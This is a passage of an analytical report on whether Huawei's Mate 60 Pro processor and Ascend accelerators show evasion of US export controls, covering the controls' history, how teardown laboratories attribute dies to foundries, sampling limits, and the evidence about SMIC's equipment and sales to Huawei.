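# Chinese Chip Breakthroughs as Evidence of Export-Control Evasion: The Mate 60 Pro and the TSMC Dies in Huawei's Ascend Accelerators

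## What did the export controls forbid, and what could explain an unexpected Chinese chip?

Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from a growing number of Chinese companies. Its main target has been Huawei, which makes phones and telecommunications equipment. Two Huawei products have since surprised outside observers. In August 2023 the company launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that the controls should have kept it from obtaining, and members of the US Congress alleged a violation. The processor turned out to come from a Chinese factory run by the contract chipmaker SMIC. In October 2024 observers learned that Huawei's Ascend accelerators, packaged chips for AI computation that were thought to be Chinese-made, contained silicon from TSMC in Taiwan. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei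 since September 2020.

### From a design to a finished product

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips with specialised software. It depends on a foundry, a company such as TSMC or SMIC that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, to fabricate them. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up the circuits layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), etches the pattern into the film and inspects the result. It then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that do the computing.

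Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use. Because a foundry's costs depend on how many wafers it processes, halving the yield doubles the cost of each good die. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study of the Mate 60 Pro by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes industry sources who put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent in 2023. TSMC had reached 76 percent in 2017, early in its production of the same generation of chips.

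Yield also falls as dies get larger. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the fall is exponential if defects are spread evenly across the wafer. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. So if half of all dies of one size work, only a quarter of dies twice that size will. CSIS bases its calculations on 550 Huawei phone processors per wafer. A logic die of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, measures about 665 square millimetres, and a standard wafer fits at most 100 of them. A foundry that can make enough processors for a phone maker may therefore still struggle to make enough accelerators for a data centre.

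Packaging connects the dies to the rest of the device and, in an accelerator, to one another. The 910C holds two logic dies, which Huawei designed. Beside them sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, and everything rests on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Huawei sells the package under its own brand. People use the word "chip" for both the die and the whole package, which causes a lot of confusion about where a chip "comes from". Epoch AI reports that analysts who took the 910C apart to identify its components (a teardown) found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

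### How to reach 7nm without the best machines

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it by a size in nanometres, though nothing on a 7nm chip has to measure seven nanometres. The patterns are still very fine, and printing them is the hard part of making the chip.

Most lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The most advanced of these use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can print features down to 38 nanometres, according to ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. To print finer features, manufacturers use multi-patterning. They divide the shapes of one layer between two or more masks (the stencils through which the light passes) and print each mask separately, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*. This lets them print shapes that are too close together for a single mask. Each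 extra pass takes machine time, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin dies.

Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a much shorter wavelength than DUV. At 7nm, one EUV exposure can replace about three DUV exposures, which shortens production and tends to raise yield. Whether EUV is also cheaper depends on how many DUV passes it replaces and how many dies the extra passes would have spoiled. An analysis on SemiWiki, an industry site, argues that printing a layer twice with DUV costs much less than printing it once with EUV.

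Only ASML builds EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China, but 7nm chips can be made without them. Much of the astonishment at the Mate 60 Pro came from a belief that they could not. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, written by Dick James for the teardown firm TechInsights, pointed out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products with DUV alone. SMIC had too. By July 2022 at the latest, it was selling a simpler 7nm chip for mining cryptocurrency, made with a process it called N+1. The phone's processor used the successor, N+2, which SMIC had been developing since at least early 2020.

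### The controls up to September 2023

The main instrument at first was the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods without a licence. Huawei and 68 of its affiliates were added on 16 May 2019 because a US indictment had charged Huawei with violating sanctions on Iran, according to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS set a "presumption of denial" for licences. According to Harjani (2023), in *China’s Chip Industry*, the department still approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, and stopped approving them altogether only in January 2023.

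The listing also had a large gap, because it applied only to goods under US jurisdiction, which generally excluded chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to HiSilicon's designs. Huawei responded to the listing by replacing American chips with its own.

In May 2020 BIS tried to close the gap by revising the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology or equipment. Every 7nm factory depends on such equipment, so the rule covered TSMC. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September, the law firm Thompson Hine noted. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, said that production of the company's high-end Kirin phone processors would end on 15 September, Fortune (2020) reported.

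The May version of the rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, and Huawei used the summer to buy other companies' chips in bulk. In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed that limit. From then on, a supplier needed a licence for any chip made in a plant with US-derived equipment, "no matter from whose design", if it knew that the chip would go into a Huawei product or that Huawei was a party to the deal as buyer, intermediary or end user. The rule also covers transfers within a country, so a sale from one Chinese company to another can break it.

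The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Under its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), officials would presume to deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case. Almost no equipment met that test, because most machines that make 14nm chips can also make 7nm chips. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of them. Exporters made this argument in their applications, which the department frequently approved. It granted 188 licences for SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, in the same six months. Machines that American firms built in Singapore or Malaysia sometimes needed no licence at all. The listing did definitely block EUV machines, although only a Dutch company could supply them.

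The rules of 7 October 2022, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), went much further and applied to China as a whole. They required licences for the most powerful AI chips and for equipment bound for any Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14nm and below, or memory chips beyond certain thresholds. They also restricted the help that Americans could give such factories. Their weakness was again that they depended on what the seller knew, because most kinds of equipment were prohibited only for certain factories and uses. A machine that could not be shipped to SMIC's two most advanced plants in Shanghai could lawfully go to a plant that made older chips.

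America's allies followed late. Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with deliveries under existing Dutch licences permitted until the end of the year. Chinese companies bought while they could: imports of chipmaking equipment came to $5.0 billion in June and July 2023, against $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, by a *Financial Times* count that CSIS cites. (Washington tightened its own rules again from October 2023.)

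These rules govern transactions, based on who sells what to whom, with what knowledge and for what use. None of them bans a 7nm chip in itself, so the chip alone will rarely be enough to establish whether anyone broke a rule.

### Five explanations for a surprising chip

The most ordinary explanation is that a Chinese foundry made the chip with tools it had bought lawfully. SMIC had ample opportunity to buy such tools before October 2022, and afterwards could still buy from Japan and the Netherlands. Those purchases broke no rule, but selling the chips to Huawei could, because the August 2020 rule applies no matter when the foundry acquired its American machines. CSIS concludes that SMIC's production for Huawei seems to violate that rule. The rule would not have covered the same phone processor sold to a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List. It is American law, and China never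 agreed to it. If the tools were bought lawfully, there should be licences and customs records, and the foundry's progress should be visible in earlier, simpler chips, as SMIC's was in the mining chip.

A foundry might also have made the chip in China with machines, spare parts or software obtained in breach of the controls. The die would look the same as one made with legally obtained tools. Jason Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, wrote that TechInsights could measure the mining chip's structures and identify its materials, but could not tell which tools had made it. Evidence of a breach therefore has to come from the supply chain. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the American toolmaker had agreed to the penalty. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials had sent about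 $126 million worth of ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the US Entity List without a licence. The law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies that company as SMIC. Kharon reports that BIS had Applied Materials' internal communications to work from. The BIS announcement does not connect the machines with any particular chip.

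The seller was at fault in that case, but if a front company lies to an exporter about where a machine is going, the buyer alone may be in breach. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC used a network of such companies, but they disagreed about how much got through. One called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said rumours about complete machines were entirely false.

An unexpected chip could also come from old stock. Huawei hoarded chips before the 2020 deadlines, and using them later breaks no rule. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* found that TSMC had made the laptop's Kirin 9006C processor, which was packaged in the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before shipments had to stop. Before that finding, observers had argued over whether the processor meant SMIC had advanced to 5nm. Stockpiled chips should have old dates on their packages, and the supply should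 eventually run out. Huawei's had reportedly dwindled by the end of 2022, according to Harjani.

A TSMC die with a later date suggests third-party diversion, in which another firm orders the chips in its own name and passes them on. This breaks the American rule because Huawei is the end user. Whether the foundry is to blame depends on what it knew or should have found out about its customer. The best evidence is in the foundry's records, which can be used to match a design and an order with the product that turned up elsewhere. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. An official told AFP, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), that TSMC had halted shipments to the customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities.

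Smuggling, the movement of finished controlled goods into a country where suppliers may not sell them, does not easily explain an unexpected Chinese chip, because anyone who opens a smuggled Nvidia accelerator can see that it is Nvidia's. It can explain why a Chinese company has more computing power than expected, or how foreign memory got into a Chinese package. Smuggling breaks the American licensing rules if the item needs a licence, but some Nvidia products did not need one. In September 2023 Nvidia could still lawfully sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections between them. Evidence of smuggling would be missing goods, such as accelerators that BIS inspectors cannot find when they visit the declared buyer. Under its October 2022 policy, BIS starts to blacklist companies if their government has blocked a check for 60 days.

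More than one of these explanations can apply to the same chip. SMIC had become better at making 7nm chips by 2023, but it also appears to have broken US law by making them for Huawei. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had probably designed the processor with pirated American software. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix, which said that it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the sanctions and was investigating how its chips had ended up in the phone.

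## How can a laboratory tell which factory made a chip?

An unexpected chip could be evidence of a capable Chinese foundry, an old stockpile or a diverted order. To tell which, an analyst first needs to know who made the die. Huawei did not advertise this for the Mate 60 Pro. Finding out requires buying the product, taking it apart and comparing the chips inside with chips of known origin.

### From the shop to the electron microscope

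The analyst buys several copies of the chip, because the work destroys them. Laboratories often use up one sample on the first cut, and a mistake in preparing another can ruin it, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on reverse-engineering chips.

The laboratory first looks for clues on the outside of the package, which has a part number, usually a code for the year and week of packaging, and perhaps a country code. X-rays can show how the dies inside are stacked before the package is opened. Acid then dissolves a plastic package. If a metal lid covers several dies, the laboratory mills it off.

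The bare die has its own marks, which the foundry forms along with the circuits. They are harder to alter than print on a package, but they usually identify the design rather than the foundry. The analyst also photographs the whole die. This "die shot" shows processor cores, graphics units and memory arrays as distinct blocks whose areas are easy to measure.

To find out who made a chip, a laboratory can examine a cross-section of the die, which exposes the materials and geometry of the manufacturing process, according to *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026). This takes much less work than recovering the complete circuit, which requires stripping the die layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Each layer can take up to 1,000 images.

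Analysts usually make such a cut with a beam of ions. According to the security firm IOActive (2024), the analyst deposits a protective metal cap over the spot, makes a rough cut a short distance away, cuts more finely up to the exact place, and then images the exposed face with an electron beam. One cut is rarely enough, because successive layers of wiring run at right angles to each other. A cut in one direction shows the ends of the wires in the even-numbered layers, and a perpendicular cut shows those in the odd-numbered layers.

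The analyst then measures pitch, the distance from one feature to the next of the same kind. In a modern transistor, current flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on and off. The chip therefore has a fin pitch, a gate pitch, and a metal pitch for each layer of wiring above the transistors. Two other useful measurements are the height of a standard cell (the small block from which designers assemble logic) and the area of a memory cell, which stores one bit and repeats millions of times across the chip.

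### Why the dimensions point to a foundry

A foundry sets these dimensions when it develops a process, and its customers have to design within them. Different chips made with the same process therefore share them, while a design that moves to another foundry normally has to be laid out again. For example, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reported that the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor from 2024, had a different circuit arrangement from the previous model but the same smallest features and wiring layers. The chip was made with SMIC's N+2 process, like its predecessor, although rumours had predicted a 5nm chip.

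No single dimension is enough to identify the process that made a chip. SMIC's first 7nm process, N+1, fitted 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, about the same as the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, even though its fin pitch was larger than that of TSMC's 10nm process and its gate pitch and second-layer metal pitch were the same. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that SMIC reached this density with standard cells only 6 wiring tracks tall, against 8.25 at TSMC's 10nm, and with narrower gaps between neighbouring cells. This combination was also evidence against the popular theory that SMIC had simply copied TSMC's 7nm process, because SMIC's pitches were larger and some of its space-saving techniques were more advanced than TSMC's.

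Such a combination can identify a factory only if the laboratory has data from a chip of known origin to compare it with. Lippmann, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards a Comprehensive System for Physical Hardware Inspection for Trust* that inspection is most effective when there is a known reference sample. In a small test, *Counterfeit Detection by Semiconductor Process Technology Inspection* (2023) compared measured transistor profiles with those of the expected processes and judged all seven samples correctly. TechInsights used a reference to identify the maker of the Kirin 9006C, the laptop processor that some observers had taken for a Chinese 5nm chip. Its wiring stack and process matched those of the Kirin 9000, which TechInsights had already examined and knew TSMC had made.

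If nobody has seen a process before, there is no reference data to match it against, so the analyst has to argue from its similarities to the foundry's earlier processes and its differences from those of other foundries. This evidence is weaker than a match, but it can still be convincing. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, a second laboratory's account of that phone's processor, says that its analysts "assumed" the process was SMIC's N+2.

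The dimensions identify a process, so telling apart two factories that run the same process requires subtler measurements. *Electronic forensic techniques for manufacturer attribution* (2016) describes 159 test chips from two factories, with built-in circuits that measured tiny manufacturing variations. Their measurements identified the factory with up to 98.7 percent accuracy. Commercial chips seldom have such circuits, but *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (2016) used electrical measurements to separate copies of a Texas Instruments radio chip made in two factories. Both methods need chips known to come from the factories in question, which an outsider may not be able to get.

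SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the Chinese government's direction, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). A die with SMIC's dimensions could soon come from a factory that SMIC does not run.

### A "7nm" chip with finer wires than Intel's

That teardown examined the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Observers had spent months guessing whether it was a 5nm chip, a 6nm chip or an improved version of N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that SMIC had made it with N+3, a denser process developed from its 7nm process that still fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner published measurements. For comparison, they also took apart a cheap phone processor made with N6, a TSMC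 process that uses EUV.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard-cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Local metal pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 |

These numbers come from a handful of cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner advise treating the smallest ones as approximate.

The local metal pitch made headlines because it is tighter than the 36 nanometres of Intel's newest laptop processors, which are made with a process called 18A. But N+3 has 38 percent fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A. The local metal layer consists mostly of short wires inside a single standard cell. Intel supplies power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front, so the wires there can be further apart.

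Density depends more directly on the size of the cells. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, but N+3's cells are 5 percent shorter, which accounts for essentially all of its 5 percent higher density. Memory cells are also easy to misjudge if their transistor counts differ. The one that Ahmad and Wagner measured covers 0.0463 square micrometres, which is large for this class of process, but it has eight transistors. They estimate that the densest six-transistor version covers 0.0260 square micrometres, slightly less than TSMC's on N6.

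N+3 is labelled 7nm, but it has the density of TSMC's 6nm process, N6, and finer local wires than Intel's 18A. SMIC has improved since 2022 despite the unchanged label, but its finer metal pitch does not mean that it has overtaken Intel. It appears to print the finest wires by quadruple patterning, which takes more steps than the double patterning that is enough for N6. The finished chip performs about as well as those in the leading Android phones of three years earlier.

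Process labels could become even less informative. Huawei promises in its roadmap to reach a density equivalent to a "14A" process by 2031, but it calculates density by counting the transistors in every layer of a stack of dies and dividing by the area of the package. Ahmad and Wagner note that one of AMD's 2026 accelerators already far exceeds that target when measured the same way.

### What the silicon leaves open

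A good teardown can identify the process used to make a chip, and usually the foundry as well. The die marks and the arrangement of the blocks can also show who designed it. Sometimes a teardown can narrow down when the chip was made. One of the Kirin 9030 phones contained memory made with a Samsung process that has been in volume production since 2022, so it is very unlikely that the memory came from the stock Huawei built up before the 2020 deadlines.

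The tools used to make a chip are harder to identify. Ahmad and Wagner could see whether a layer needed double or quadruple patterning, but they declined to say from their cross-sections which layers of the TSMC chip had used EUV. The spacing of the fins in the Kirin 9030's processor cores fitted more than one patterning method. The analysts found a simpler explanation only after they also considered the fins of a nearby memory array: SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart and multiplies them by four. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and offers subscribers the complete set of lithography masks, layer by layer, though these too are reconstructed from finished silicon.

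A laboratory also can't tell from a die who ordered it, what route it took, how many others exist or whether the sale was lawful. TSMC made the first version of Huawei's Ascend 910, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, and could lawfully do so until 2020. If another company had ordered an identical die in its own name two years later, a laboratory could not have told the two apart under any microscope.

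### How people misread chips

The marks on a chip's package are poor evidence of which factory made the die. A date code refers to packaging, which can happen long after fabrication and in another country, and a company can print what it likes on a package. The package of the Mate 60 Pro's processor, the Kirin 9000S, bore the mark "2035-CN". PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* reported that one user of the social network X took "2035" to mean the 35th week of 2020 and concluded that the chip was a renamed Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made before the cut-off. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase took "CN" to mean that a factory in mainland China had made the chip. Measurements of the die do point to SMIC, so the NetEase article's conclusion was right, but the mark was not a good reason for it.

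The die marks could have misled people too. The Kirin 9000S die is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes how similar this is to the marks on the older, TSMC-made chips. But the number after "GFCV" differs, and so does the layout. A deliberate copy would be harder to catch. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) points out that if a counterfeiter clones a layout exactly and has it made in another factory, small manufacturing variations may be the only remaining difference.

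Die shots circulate widely online, but the amount a familiar block has shrunk does not by itself identify the process, because better layout can also make a block smaller. The mid-sized processor cores of the Kirin 9030 are about 22 percent smaller than those of its predecessor, with almost the same architecture. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of the reduction to the new process and the rest, probably, to better layout, but nobody could tell from the photograph alone how much each contributed. Cross-sections can also mislead if the analyst does not know exactly where the cut landed. In the same teardown, a cut intended to go through graphics logic showed a baffling pattern of fins, and a chemical analysis revealed that it had gone through the adjacent memory.

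The sample may also be unusual. Some of the Mate 80 Pro Max phones that SemiAnalysis bought had memory from Samsung, and others had memory from CXMT, a Chinese company. A laboratory with only one phone could have announced either that Huawei still relied on foreign memory or that it no longer did, depending on which phone it bought.

### How many chips would someone have to open?

Suppose a share p of the chips of some model comes from a foundry other than A. The chance that n chips, chosen independently at random, all come from A is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If a laboratory opens n chips and finds that all of them come from A, it can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any p for which that chance is less than 5 percent, which means any p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

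| Chips opened, all from foundry A | Largest share from elsewhere still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if a laboratory takes apart ten chips, which is a lot for a teardown, and all ten match, up to a quarter of production could still have come from somewhere else. For larger samples of n matching chips, that upper limit is roughly 3/n, so reducing it to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many chips. *Silicon Dating* (2020) notes that destructive tests in general restrict inspectors to a small sample, so they are less likely to find a few counterfeits in a large batch.

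A surprising result is much more informative than an expected one. If the first chip turns out to come from foundry B, that one chip is enough to establish that some chips in this product come from B. It gives little information about how many do, because by the same reasoning, one random chip from B rules out only shares below 5 percent.

This holds only if the samples are independent, and chips bought on one market usually are not. A shop's stock may come from a single delivery, and the processors in that delivery from a few wafers. One wafer holds about 550 phone processors, so ten phones from the same carton could easily contain ten dies from the same wafer. They would then count as one sample, and the limit would return to 95 percent. Even a correlation of 0.5 between samples would raise the limit to about 80 percent, because the standard correction from survey statistics reduces the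 effective sample from ten chips to fewer than two.

Buying different versions of the product in different cities and months helps, but not for chips that are never sold in shops. Data-centre accelerators mostly go straight to large customers, and the few that outsiders obtain may not be typical.

### Who does this work, and who pays for it?

The leading chip-teardown firm for decades has been TechInsights, based in Ottawa. TechInsights' *The Trusted Source for Semiconductor Insights* reports more than 100,000 chip teardowns and more than 650 customers. According to a profile on SemiWiki, the customers include investors, manufacturers, governments and patent lawyers looking for evidence of infringement. News organisations pay for some of the politically interesting work. The firm examined the Mate 60 Pro for Bloomberg News, according to TechHQ's *A teardown of the latest laptop shows a chip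 made in Taiwan*, and later did the same with the laptop.

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis announced its own laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, whose first public report was on the Kirin 9030. It had spent about 18 months building the laboratory and had already sold teardowns of data-centre chips. The company says that its rival is up for sale and has neglected its equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* notes that nobody has officially confirmed this. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, and its report advertises custom teardowns several times. The report's title uses the comparison most flattering to SMIC, which the report later calls "cherry picked".

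TechInsights generally publishes its conclusions for free and sells the supporting evidence. Anyone can read that the Kirin 9030 is an N+3 chip, but only customers of its platform can see the dimensions and density comparisons. Writing about N+1 in 2022, Jones told readers who wanted the exact pitches to buy them from TechInsights. SemiAnalysis published most of its pitches for N+3 but kept its analysis of materials and manufacturing steps for subscribers.

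Universities are in no position to check a commercial laboratory's findings on a 7nm chip. *SoK* reviewed 40 academic publications on chip reverse engineering that stated the process node. Most dealt with chips at 28nm or older, and only four with FinFET transistors. The realistic check is to compare the findings with another commercial laboratory's. The two commercial laboratories agree on at least the Kirin 9030, which both say was made with the N+3 process.

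## Was the Mate 60 Pro processor evidence of evasion?

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary responsible for the export controls, was visiting China. Chinese state media treated the phone as a defeat for Washington. The commentator Bill Bishop called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed, arguing that state media would hardly have celebrated the phone if Beijing had disapproved of the timing.

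For the first few days, outsiders had little evidence beyond the ambiguous mark on the processor's package. In early September TechInsights took a phone apart and had its first results within a day. The processor, the Kirin 9000S, measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. Features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The die's dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those of any 5nm process TechInsights had examined. After measuring the fins, the gates and the lowest layers of wiring, the firm concluded that SMIC had used its second-generation 7nm process, N+2. On 6 September Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, was still declining to comment until he knew more about the chip's "character and composition".

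So the processor was Chinese-made, which rules out most of the ways Huawei could have got round the ban on foreign chips. Two other breaches remained possible. SMIC might have obtained its machines illegally, and regardless of how it obtained them, it might have had no right to sell the chip to Huawei. The evidence for an illegal sale is much stronger.

### Old stock, diversion and smuggling

The Mate 60 Pro's processor was made on a coarser process than the 5nm one TSMC used for the Kirin 9000, so it was not a leftover Kirin 9000 with a new name. That had been a reasonable suspicion, because Huawei had stockpiled chips before the 2020 deadlines. The processor also could not have been the old design moved unchanged to a Chinese factory, because the same circuits take up more room on a coarser process and the new die was barely larger than the old one.

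The processor would be a case of third-party diversion only if a foreign foundry had made the die for a front company. The die's features suggested that SMIC had made it, but this was at first an inference because TechInsights had no earlier N+2 chip to compare it with. Later evidence has supported the attribution. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, was still cautious, telling Congress "We'll assume that it was SMIC," according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. By then Bloomberg had found sources who knew which machines SMIC had used to make the chip.

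Smuggling doesn't explain the processor either, since there was no foreign chip of this kind to smuggle. If anything inside the Mate 60 Pro suggested diversion, it was the SK Hynix memory, though the processor got most of the attention. ChinaTalk noted that nearly all of the other components came from Chinese firms and called the memory "rather sketchy", hoping that Huawei had merely stockpiled it. Buying the memory before the 2020 deadlines would have been lawful, but buying it later through a middleman would have broken the same rule as diverting a processor.

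### SMIC had already made a 7nm chip

A year earlier, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* had reported that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" for a cryptocurrency-mining chip. The firm suggested that the chip might be a step towards a "true 7nm process", one with small memory cells as well as small logic. It then compared the chip with TSMC's 7nm process, confirmed the finding and reported many similarities.

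The title of that second analysis, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, is misleading. The text says only that sanctions restricted access to the *most advanced* equipment, which is correct, since SMIC had no EUV machines but had plenty of other Western equipment. Anyone who relied on the title in 2022 would have thought that China no longer needed foreign tools, and would have been confused by the later argument over where SMIC had got them.

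The phone processor was an advance on the mining chip. According to CSIS, mining chips are easier to make because they lack the dense memory that a phone processor needs. But CSIS also argues that SMIC's main limitation in 2021 was inexperience in running the process, not necessarily a lack of machines. SMIC also did much of its work on N+2 before the broad controls of October 2022. By July 2023, reports that Huawei would return to 5G phones with a 7nm SMIC chip were so common that Chinese executives were discussing them in public.

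CSIS found the chip less surprising than the fact that so many American officials were surprised by it. The chip went beyond what the controls were supposed to allow, but it was close to what SMIC's record suggested. If SMIC was likely to make such a chip anyway with machines it already owned, then the chip is weak evidence that it had obtained others illegally.

### Where did SMIC get its machines?

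SMIC had two advanced plants on one site in Shanghai. SN1 made 14nm chips, and SN2 developed and made 7nm ones. SN1 grew from 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 to 15,000 by the end of 2020. Both generations use mostly the same equipment, so SMIC owned nearly everything it needed for 7nm production before it faced serious restrictions.

This included the lithography machines. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) reported hearing that SMIC had well over 30 of ASML's advanced immersion DUV machines, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC could still import ASML's 1980i series at the time. TSMC had used the original 1980i to raise its 7nm production to more than 100,000 wafers a month.

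In March 2024, Bloomberg's *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) reported that SMIC had used machines from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, to make Huawei's chip. Bloomberg had already reported that SMIC used ASML's machines. The March report relied on anonymous sources, but its claim is easy to believe. CSIS had written months before that every 7nm factory in the world depended on controlled American technology, and its industry experts doubted that Chinese toolmakers together could supply even a tenth of the types of advanced equipment required.

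Some of Koc and Hawkins's sources said that SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 ban. Estevez told Congress much the same two weeks later. A purchase in 2021 or early 2022 could still have been illegal, though, because SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

Some equipment was shipped to SMIC illegally in 2021 and 2022. BIS fined Applied Materials in 2026 for 56 such shipments, according to Freifeld and Ward, reporting for Reuters. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that Applied Materials partly built ion implanters in the United States and sent them, with further components, to its subsidiary in South Korea, which assembled and tested them and shipped them to SMIC. The company argued that the work in Korea was a "substantial transformation", which made the machines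 foreign and could take them outside American jurisdiction. BIS rejected this, holding that a machine begun in the United States stays American if the work abroad adds few or no foreign parts.

The case shows that a Chinese foundry can receive machines in breach of the controls without deceiving anyone, but not that the Kirin 9000S depended on those machines. They went to SMIC and its subsidiaries, and neither BIS nor the law firm says they were in SN2. It also isn't clear that BIS would have refused a licence. It approved many exports to SMIC in the first months after the listing, and according to CSIS's sources, it began refusing nearly all applications for the most advanced plants only after August 2021.

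Patel and colleagues accused SMIC itself of buying tools "for 28nm", using them for 7nm and "lying to the firms faces". This would be easy, since most tools work for both, and hard for an exporter to detect. But Patel and colleagues cite no documents, and CSIS, which quotes the passage at length, says nobody had offered proof either way.

Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought the chips were sufficient proof of evasion. In a letter the committee published as *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls* (2024), he called the 7nm breakthroughs of SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs the advanced plants, a "smoking gun". He argued that if SMIC had respected its licences, SMIC South would lack the American tools, parts and components to make such chips. He also saw a weakness in the licensing, because BIS might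 refuse a machine for SMIC South but approve the same machine for an unrestricted SMIC plant, even though the two were connected by a "wafer bridge" built to move wafers between factories.

The wafer bridge is a good reason to inspect the plants, but it doesn't prove evasion. SMIC South could have acquired the tools before October 2022, and it could have replaced American parts with non-American ones. Koc and Hawkins report that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China in 2024. CSIS's sources said that South Korean firms were selling spare parts and maintenance for American equipment.

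Estevez predicted that the old machines "will ossify over time, and that process will be degraded" (Alper and Freifeld, 2024). This has not happened so far. SMIC has kept its 7nm production going and has developed a denser process, so it must be getting parts and service from somewhere. The longer that continues, the less a stockpile from before 2022 can explain. But continued production is evidence of illegal supply only if SMIC needs more than Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese firms can lawfully provide, and nobody has published a calculation of that for SN2.

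### Could SMIC lawfully make the chip for Huawei?

The chip's sale to Huawei is easier to assess than the purchase of the machines that made it, because the August 2020 rule applies to any chip made for Huawei at a plant with US-derived equipment, regardless of when the plant bought the equipment.

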